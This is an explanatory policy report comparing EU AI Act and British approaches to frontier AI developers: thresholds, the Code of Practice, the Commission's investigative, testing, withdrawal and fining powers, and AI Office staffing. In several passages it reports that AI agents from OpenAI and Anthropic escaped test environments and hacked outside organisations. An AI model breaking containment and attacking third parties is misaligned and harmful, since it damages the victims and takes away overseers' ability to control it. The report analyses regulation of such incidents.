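# Prospects for British and EU frontier AI regulation after 2026

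## What do Britain and the EU require of frontier AI developers at the end of 2026?

In policy, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union regulates their developers through the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Britain has no such law. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and existing sector regulators oversee particular uses of AI.

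A company that releases the same model in the EU and Britain therefore has legal duties in the EU that it doesn't have in Britain. The gap is probably smaller in practice, since a developer that has evaluated a model for the EU has also evaluated the model it sells in Britain. But no British law entitles AISI to see the results.

### Models, systems and uses

The AI Act starts from the category of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and has no category called frontier AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a GPAI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Because that definition is vague, the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reported in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general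 purpose AI models* (2025) that a model normally counts if its training took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative, so the law may exclude a weather model above it or include a versatile model below it. The guidelines also leave "significant generality" undefined.

The nearest legal equivalent of a frontier AI model is a GPAI model with systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models, so the class changes as the technology advances. The European Commission's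 *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges this and adds that the class may also change as society adapts.

High-risk AI systems, despite the similar name, are a separate category. They are systems used in sensitive settings, such as education, critical infrastructure, employment and medical devices. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission cites the Act's recital 97, under which a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of their data, arrange human oversight and register the system in an EU database. Most of these duties have yet to begin, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

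Recruitment software built on a GPAI model shows why the Act keeps the two sets of rules apart. The firm that sells the software knows what it is for and can check whether it treats applicants unfairly. The company that trained the underlying model cannot foresee every product customers will build, but only it can find out before release whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen or break into a power grid's computers. Such a capability exists before anyone chooses a use for the model, so rules that applied only to uses would make nobody responsible for it.

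### The duties of model developers in the EU

EU duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. They apply wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a customer who adapts someone else's model does not automatically become a provider. It also extends the rules to some models that a company runs only internally, such as those essential to a service it sells.

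Every GPAI provider has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in full:

- to write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and hand it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models
- to give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
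- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a means of detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Developers have to publish only the last of these. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and makes the weights (the numbers that training produces) public, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

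*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development, sale and use. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack.

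A developer does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but it must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, as the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. The AI Office should therefore learn of a new frontier model before the public does.

The reporting duty depends heavily on what counts as a serious incident. Article 3 lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In each case the harm must have happened. Read literally, the definition would not require a developer to report a model that escaped its test environment but did no damage. This limit is awkward because near misses may be the most informative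 events for this technology.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate and fine providers.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Developers may find it hard to tell which tier they are in by judging whether their own model is "as capable as the most advanced models", so the Act adds a numerical threshold. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the threshold counts these steps regardless of how fast the computer performs them.

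The training-compute threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the Digital Omnibus's amendments.

Engineers commonly estimate training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. The formula multiplies by six because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model.

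| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimate | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 | Above, by a fifth |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 | Below, at 63% |

The smaller model could still cross the threshold later. Article 51 counts cumulative computation, so further training that added more than 3.7 × 10^24 operations would take the model over it. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a common way to save money, the estimate should count only the active parameters. A model with a very large total number of parameters can therefore be well under the threshold.

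The Commission can also designate a model below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the annex that sets out the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and computation. According to the Commission's published answers, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive. This matters for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

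CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank, cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI of around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and three above. The count rests on outside estimates and predates the models of the following summer and autumn, so the true number is surely higher now. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold like the EU's 10^25 operations covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, while better training methods let strong models fall below it. Recital 111 describes the threshold as "initial" and calls for it to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 obliges the Commission to do so when necessary by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers in the original law. The EU can therefore change which models its frontier rules cover without passing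 a new statute, whereas Britain has no statutory threshold and would need a statute to create one.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for frontier developers are short and general. For example, the "state-of-the-art" evaluation it requires could mean a week of tests or a year. The detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), any GPAI provider can use the chapters on transparency and copyright to show compliance with Article 53, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies that come under Article 55.

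A company may decline to sign the Code of Practice, but it must still meet every duty in the Act and satisfy the Commission that its alternative means of doing so are adequate. Signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

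The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. According to CSIS, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act's own list of serious incidents does not include cybersecurity breaches, so the Code covers some events that the Act's narrower definition would miss.

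Outside evaluation was more contentious. The Act lets developers do their own testing, but the Code requires them to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry objected that this went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions leave them some room to do so, since the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is similar to an old one.

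By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories to the Code of Practice, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". Meta declined to sign, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies into the Code. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. These absences matter less for the leading closed models, whose developers have accepted the safety chapter, than for open-weight models, which anyone can download and a regulator can hardly withdraw.

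### Britain's sector regulators and voluntary testing

British policy is to regulate AI where it is used. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the minister replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists discrimination law, data protection law and sector-specific requirements as the main provisions that apply there. A job applicant rejected by biased recruitment software can rely on discrimination and data protection law much as she could if a person had made the decision.

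Those laws do not apply to the company that trained the model, at least not for the dangers covered by the EU's Article 55. If a developer's own tests show that a new model can plan and carry out a cyberattack, no British AI statute obliges the developer to tell anyone, fix the model or delay its release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by a cross-party group of MPs, states that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

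Britain does have AISI, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its main job is to test new models for dangerous capabilities before and after their release, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. In October, the minister for AI told Parliament that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was working on the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Narayan also said that the government had spent the previous weeks talking to the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. A government with a legal right to test the models would have had less need for those talks.

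In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused to give access before release, contrary to what companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit the year before. In the November 2026 report, MPs raise the issue again and go further. They write that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The lack of any guaranteed action seems the most serious problem, because a developer can still release a model after AISI finds a fault that the developer missed.

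The same report lists ten gaps in the British framework, and EU law fills only some of them. The EU has a legal right of access, compulsory incident reports and a power to halt deployment, but it has little to ensure independent checks on companies' safety claims beyond the Code's qualified rule on outside evaluators. It has also made little more progress than Britain on the first gap, the lack of any public definition of acceptable risk. The frameworks that CSIS compared mostly have developers set their own tiers of acceptable risk and disclose how they did it.

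A legal right to check developers' claims does not give a regulator the expertise to do so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the Act's heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Britain's AISI already has much of that capacity but no legal right to insist on using it.

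The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows British ministers to make regulations on AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but they had not done so by mid-October, according to Rough. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, deals with essential services. Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI.

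### How the split arose

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, both governments were worried about the same models. The EU was already negotiating a draft AI Act designed around uses of AI, and legislators hurried to add rules for the new general-purpose models. Britain had no bill under way. It convened the Bletchley Park summit, got developers to agree to testing before release, and founded AISI. The AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, just as the Labour Party came to power in Britain promising binding rules for the most powerful models. Labour has not legislated for them. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to MPs that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Six months later the EU's duties for GPAI providers began to apply. The two approaches probably differ more because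 the EU already had a bill it could add to than because of any disagreement about the dangers, since AISI's work on cyber and biological risks overlaps heavily with the risks developers assess under the Code.

### The two regimes compared

| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on frontier developers | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public training summary (Article 53); evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity (Article 55) | None specific to frontier models; general law and sector regulators cover uses |
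| Access for testing | The Commission can require access to a model | AISI tests by agreement, and a developer may refuse |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for models with systemic risk; the Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | No duty specific to frontier AI; developers decide what to disclose |
| Power to stop a release | No approval needed beforehand; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | No power specific to frontier models |
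| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None, since there is no frontier duty to breach |

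## What can the Commission now do to a frontier AI developer, and will it?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from a frontier developer, test its model, require changes to it, have it taken off the EU market and fine the company. By 6 December it had publicly used only the first of these powers. It had sent information requests to more than thirty AI companies and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had announced no formal proceedings against a model developer under the AI Act, no finding that one had broken the rules, and no fine.

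The Commission is preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The cases concern AI agents that broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. No case has yet gone further than these two, so they are the best available guide to how the procedure works.

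### What can start a case

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act set out the enforcement procedure, and Article 101 sets out the fines. Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce.

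A case can begin with a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. A company that has built a product on someone else's model can also complain about that model's provider under Article 89. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the AI Office has opened separate channels for these companies, for complaints from citizens and other businesses, and for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. Unlike other complainants, a company that built on the model must be allowed to comment before the Commission closes the case, if its complaint led to formal proceedings.

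A developer's own incident report can also start a case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both developers had briefed the Commission by 31 July. The Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August.

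### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already oblige it to keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. This is the Commission's most basic power, because outsiders know little about how a developer trains, tests and guards its models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them from the point of view of a lawyer who represents GPAI providers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

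Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described some of the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked certain developers of the most advanced models how they prevent a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than thirty companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

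According to Euractiv, if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the developer risks a fine only if it fails to answer that too. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine. The Commission may find this offence easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. It needs documents that contradict an answer to show that the answer was false, but to show that a risk assessment was inadequate, it must first establish what an adequate one would have been.

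### Testing the model

If the documents don't provide enough information, or the scientific panel has issued an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The practical rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August.

The regulation entitles the Commission to request much deeper access than a customer has, including the model's source code and weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while the model is running. This can include all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. Deeper access matters because a commercial model usually comes with filters that block dangerous requests. A tester who has only the commercial version learns how well the filters work, but little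 about what a thief could do with the weights once the filters were removed.

Two other provisions address ways a developer could undermine a test without refusing it. The Commission can set minimum speeds and capacities for the access, so a company cannot technically comply while allowing very few queries. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, because a developer that could read the test questions might train the next version of its model to pass them.

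The Commission can now fine a developer for refusing access to a model. In the spring of 2026 it could only ask. It was then pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse, May 2026) reported that OpenAI, meanwhile, was offering access to its own latest model. Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Agence Europe. Before August, therefore, the EU's access to the most capable models depended on whether each company chose to cooperate, as Britain's still does.

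The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. It could have begun one privately, since nothing suggests that it has to publicise a demand for access.

### Changes to a model, and withdrawal

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding of guilt.

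In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must show a breach on first examination. A developer subject to such an order would probably challenge it. The developer could argue that the Commission, which adopted this procedural regulation itself, had given itself more power than the Act allows.

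On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market, and that even if it could, a model might remain available on the internet. The first claim seems wrong, since Article 93 provides for such restrictions. The second has some merit. The Commission cannot switch off a computer in California, and a company that ignored a withdrawal order would face a fine, so compliance depends on how much the company wants to keep doing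 business in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably want to a great deal, and either could block EU customers from a model that runs on its own servers. An order would do much less to restrict an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The developer's rights

Article 94 gives a developer under investigation the same protections at each stage as the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety enforcement. The Commission must give reasons for any measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, allow the developer at least ten working days to respond before taking it.

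Fines require a longer procedure. The Commission opens proceedings, investigates, and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may disregard anything that arrives later. The company cannot ask to see the evidence in the Commission's file until it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company must name in advance, can normally read the whole file unredacted but may not share it with the company.

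This arrangement exists because the file may contain secrets of other companies, including rivals and the victims of an incident. But it makes the defence harder, because the engineers who know most about the model are the developer's employees, who cannot see the full evidence.

If the Commission decides there are no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by formal decision. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the decision rested on false or incomplete information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground is unusual, and it seems sensible for AI because researchers often find that a model can do more than its developer believed at release.

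The Commission has ample time to impose a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rule that gives it five years from the conduct in question. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops, and investigative steps by the Commission interrupt the period.

### How large a fine could be

Article 101 allows a fine when a provider has, intentionally or negligently, broken the rules on GPAI models, failed to supply information, refused access for an evaluation or failed to carry out a required measure. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover of *T*:

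maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03). Below that, the fixed sum applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine is 7.5% of that.

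Under Article 101 as enacted in 2024, a company that blocks an evaluation risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its safety duties. If the maximum for blocking were lower, a developer with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse the test. Christoph gives a lower maximum, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but the article as enacted has no such tier.

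These figures are ceilings. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account any commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice. Basing the limit on the preceding year's turnover also helps fast-growing companies. If a developer's sales rose from €10 billion one year to €40 billion the next, a fine imposed in the second year could not exceed €300 million.

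The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is lower than in comparable EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, allows up to 6%, and data protection law allows up to 4%. For a company with steady sales, 3% is about eleven days' revenue. Losing the EU market could easily cost more. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all of it from one model, about eight weeks without that model would cost as much as the largest possible fine. Withdrawal is therefore probably the more serious threat for a large developer, though also harder for the Commission to justify.

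### Where the first cases stand

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen had told the scientific panel five days earlier that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models included a question about whether those models run in environments they cannot escape. In December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

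These accounts are compatible, because the rules allow the Commission to investigate before it opens formal proceedings. However, only formal proceedings can lead to a fine.

| Step | Publicly known use against model developers by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical dialogues | Under way since August 2025 |
| Information requests (Article 91) | More than thirty companies since 24 August |
| Evaluation with compelled access (Article 92) | None |
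| Required measures or binding commitments (Article 93) | None |
| Formal proceedings towards a fine | None; possible in December or January, according to Bloomberg |
| Fine (Article 101) | None |

The two companies have a serious legal argument that the AI Act does not cover these incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before its release, and both incidents happened during tests. OpenAI's incident involved models it had not released. On a broad reading of this exemption, a developer would break no EU rule on AI even if it lost control of an experimental model and the model attacked real companies.

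The Commission has several possible answers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that reaches someone else's servers is arguably in those conditions even if nobody intended it. The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said the Act should not be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that escapes.

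Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said case-by-case assessment did not give enough legal certainty, and that legislators would need to update the Act if the exemption did cover such incidents. He has a point, because a developer deciding this month how to contain an unreleased model cannot tell whether EU law applies to the decision.

Timing is also a problem, because the companies disclosed both incidents in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. They could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before 2 August. The Commission might avoid this objection by concentrating on failures that continued afterwards, such as a risk assessment that the company never corrected. Both companies sell other models in the EU, so the Commission has a stronger case for questioning their general security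 practices than for penalising the escapes themselves. A further incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, became public around the start of September and may give the Commission a case with a clearer connection to the EU.

The Commission seems likely to open at least one formal case by spring 2027. It has publicly committed itself to enforcement, and it would be awkward to drop the matter after judging the companies' first documents insufficient. A fine for the summer's incidents is much less certain.

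### Does the AI Office have enough people?

At the end of July, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Those two teams do most of the enforcement described here. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

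The usual benchmark comes from Pour Demain, a think tank that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030 and judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. The two teams' 72 people are 45% of that number. If all 38 new posts went to them, they would have 110 people, or 69%, and would need 50 more over the following three years to reach 160. These percentages overstate the staff available for supervising models, because the two teams also do other work. The Digital Omnibus has also given the AI Office direct supervision of some AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Commission was still consulting on the procedure for this supervision in the autumn.

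Comparing staff with workload helps show whether the AI Office is short-staffed, because a target from a think tank that favours stronger supervision does not prove it. The office has roughly two safety staff, including managers, for each of the eighteen or so models above the EU's computing threshold in Epoch AI's May 2026 count. The copyright requests alone went to more than thirty companies, about one for each member of the compliance team. Britain's AISI, which has no power to compel anyone, has more than 100 technical specialists.

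The scientific panel makes up part of the difference. Its 60 members include Yoshua Bengio and several researchers who test frontier models professionally. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser. According to the European Commission, the panel advises on evaluation methods, helps to classify models and alerts the AI Office to systemic risks. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping control. But its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most of them have jobs at universities. As part-time advisers, they can't run a case that might last years against a company with a large legal budget.

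The Commission also cannot count on hiring outside testers whenever it needs them. When it chooses an independent expert, it must consider whether that person has had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous twelve months. This rule is a reasonable protection against bias, but it narrows the field because many people with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working for the developers. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

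With these resources the AI Office can probably manage two serious cases at once, if it accepts that other developers will get less attention. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI developers' risk management, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In its August requests, the Commission contacted dozens of companies at once about copyright but was more selective about security.

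### Cooperation first

The European Commission says the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical compliance dialogues, in which the Office's staff and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risks. The Office may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough. The Commission said this approach would not change in August, though the dialogues might intensify.

There is a good case for trying dialogue before fines. The Act's safety duties are broad, the technology changes every few months, and nobody has yet settled what counts as an adequate evaluation of a frontier model, so a court might overturn an early fine. Dialogue also uses fewer staff than a contested case, and engineers are likely to speak more openly when lawyers are not preparing a defence. Safety improves sooner if a developer agrees to fix a security weakness within a month than if it loses a lawsuit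 over the same weakness three years later.

Critics reply that companies cooperate because they expect consequences if they don't. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups argued in a letter to the Commission's leadership that the system's credibility depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Counted from 2 August 2026, the first three months ended at the beginning of November, and the first six will end at the beginning of February 2027. Politics may also contribute to the Commission's caution, as the American administration has attacked EU fines on American technology companies.

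The record so far partly supports both sides. In August Virkkunen said that the Commission had not sent the security questions to every provider, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. Dialogue had apparently worked with those companies. It had failed with others on arguably the simplest duty in the Act, publishing a summary of training data, which requires no new science and is easy for anyone to look for. A year after that duty began, many developers had published only superficial information or none, according to Euractiv. That failure is reason to doubt that friendly contact alone will get developers to give a candid account of how a model might escape.

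The Commission did escalate, however. Three weeks after gaining the power to send formal requests, it sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic, after voluntary documents had proved inadequate. In July, the criticism that it had left its powers unused was fair only as a prediction, since it had none yet. By December, the more accurate criticism is that it has used only the mildest of them.

The Commission's enforcement of the DSA gives some idea of how fast it normally moves. The DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Christoph observes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The first DSA fine, of €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after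 the case opened. If the Commission opens an AI Act case in December or January, it will be about as quick as it was with X, and a first fine might then come around the end of 2028. The AI Office has fewer staff than the DSA team had, which suggests it will move more slowly, though a fine for withholding information could come sooner.

Any such fine would take two years, by which time the models that escaped in the summer of 2026 would be obsolete and the developer may have changed its whole approach to testing. This delay is the best argument for using Article 93 more than Article 101. Binding commitments on how developers contain unreleased models could take effect while the same kind of model is still in use, and would give other companies a public example to follow.

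### Older models and August 2027

The Commission cannot yet enforce the duties against older models. Providers of GPAI models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. After that date the duties apply to every GPAI model on the market.

The change has a limited effect on frontier models because the newest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all came out after August 2025, so their developers have had to comply from the day of release. Companies have also retired many of their older models or will do so before the deadline, and a developer that does not want to document an old model can stop offering it.

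Older open-weight models are harder to regulate. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, having trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training computation is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If Meta still offers the model in the EU in August 2027, it will have to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents involving it, even though others may be running copies without Meta's knowledge. Meta could reasonably argue that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones and should leave the systemic-risk tier. The Commission's answer would show how it intends to treat the growing number of old models above a fixed threshold.

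Because Meta has not signed the Code of Practice, the deadline may bring the first real test of how a developer proves compliance by its own methods. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that every provider determine which of its models predate August 2025 and record its reasoning. This suggests that the firm expects disputes about dates, for example over a model updated many times since release.

### What the first outcomes would show

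Other developers would learn most from a fine for breaching the safety duties in Article 55, because the Commission would have to explain what the company should have done. That explanation would become the first official account of what "state-of-the-art" testing or adequate containment means. A fine for late or misleading answers would show only that the Commission insists on prompt, accurate information. But a regulator with few staff depends on such information, so the fine could still make the dialogues much more effective. Developers might treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. A €20 million penalty, for example, would be 0.05% of turnover for a company with €40 billion in sales.

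Large companies routinely contest EU fines, so a court challenge would not by itself mean that enforcement had failed. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act, and an appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. The most useful case would concern the research exemption. If the court held that the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, developers would have legal duties during the period when they know least about what a model can do. If it held the opposite, the EU would have to amend the Act or accept that its frontier rules mostly begin at release. Either judgment would probably take years. In the meantime, a challenge to a demand for model access could hinder enforcement more than a challenge to a fine, because the Commission might be unable to test the model before a newer one replaced it.

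Continued silence would be the hardest outcome to interpret. Developers could be fixing problems in private, since the AI Office has no duty to publish every dialogue, but the AI Office could equally lack the staff or political support to go further. If the dialogues were working, the missing training summaries should appear, companies should describe changes to how they contain unreleased models, and the Commission should be able to publish commitments it had made binding. The five-year limit leaves the Commission time to act later, so a quiet winter would prove little. But if August 2027 arrived with no proceedings or commitments and the summaries still missing, the critics would probably be right.

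## What did the Digital Omnibus delay, and did it touch frontier models?

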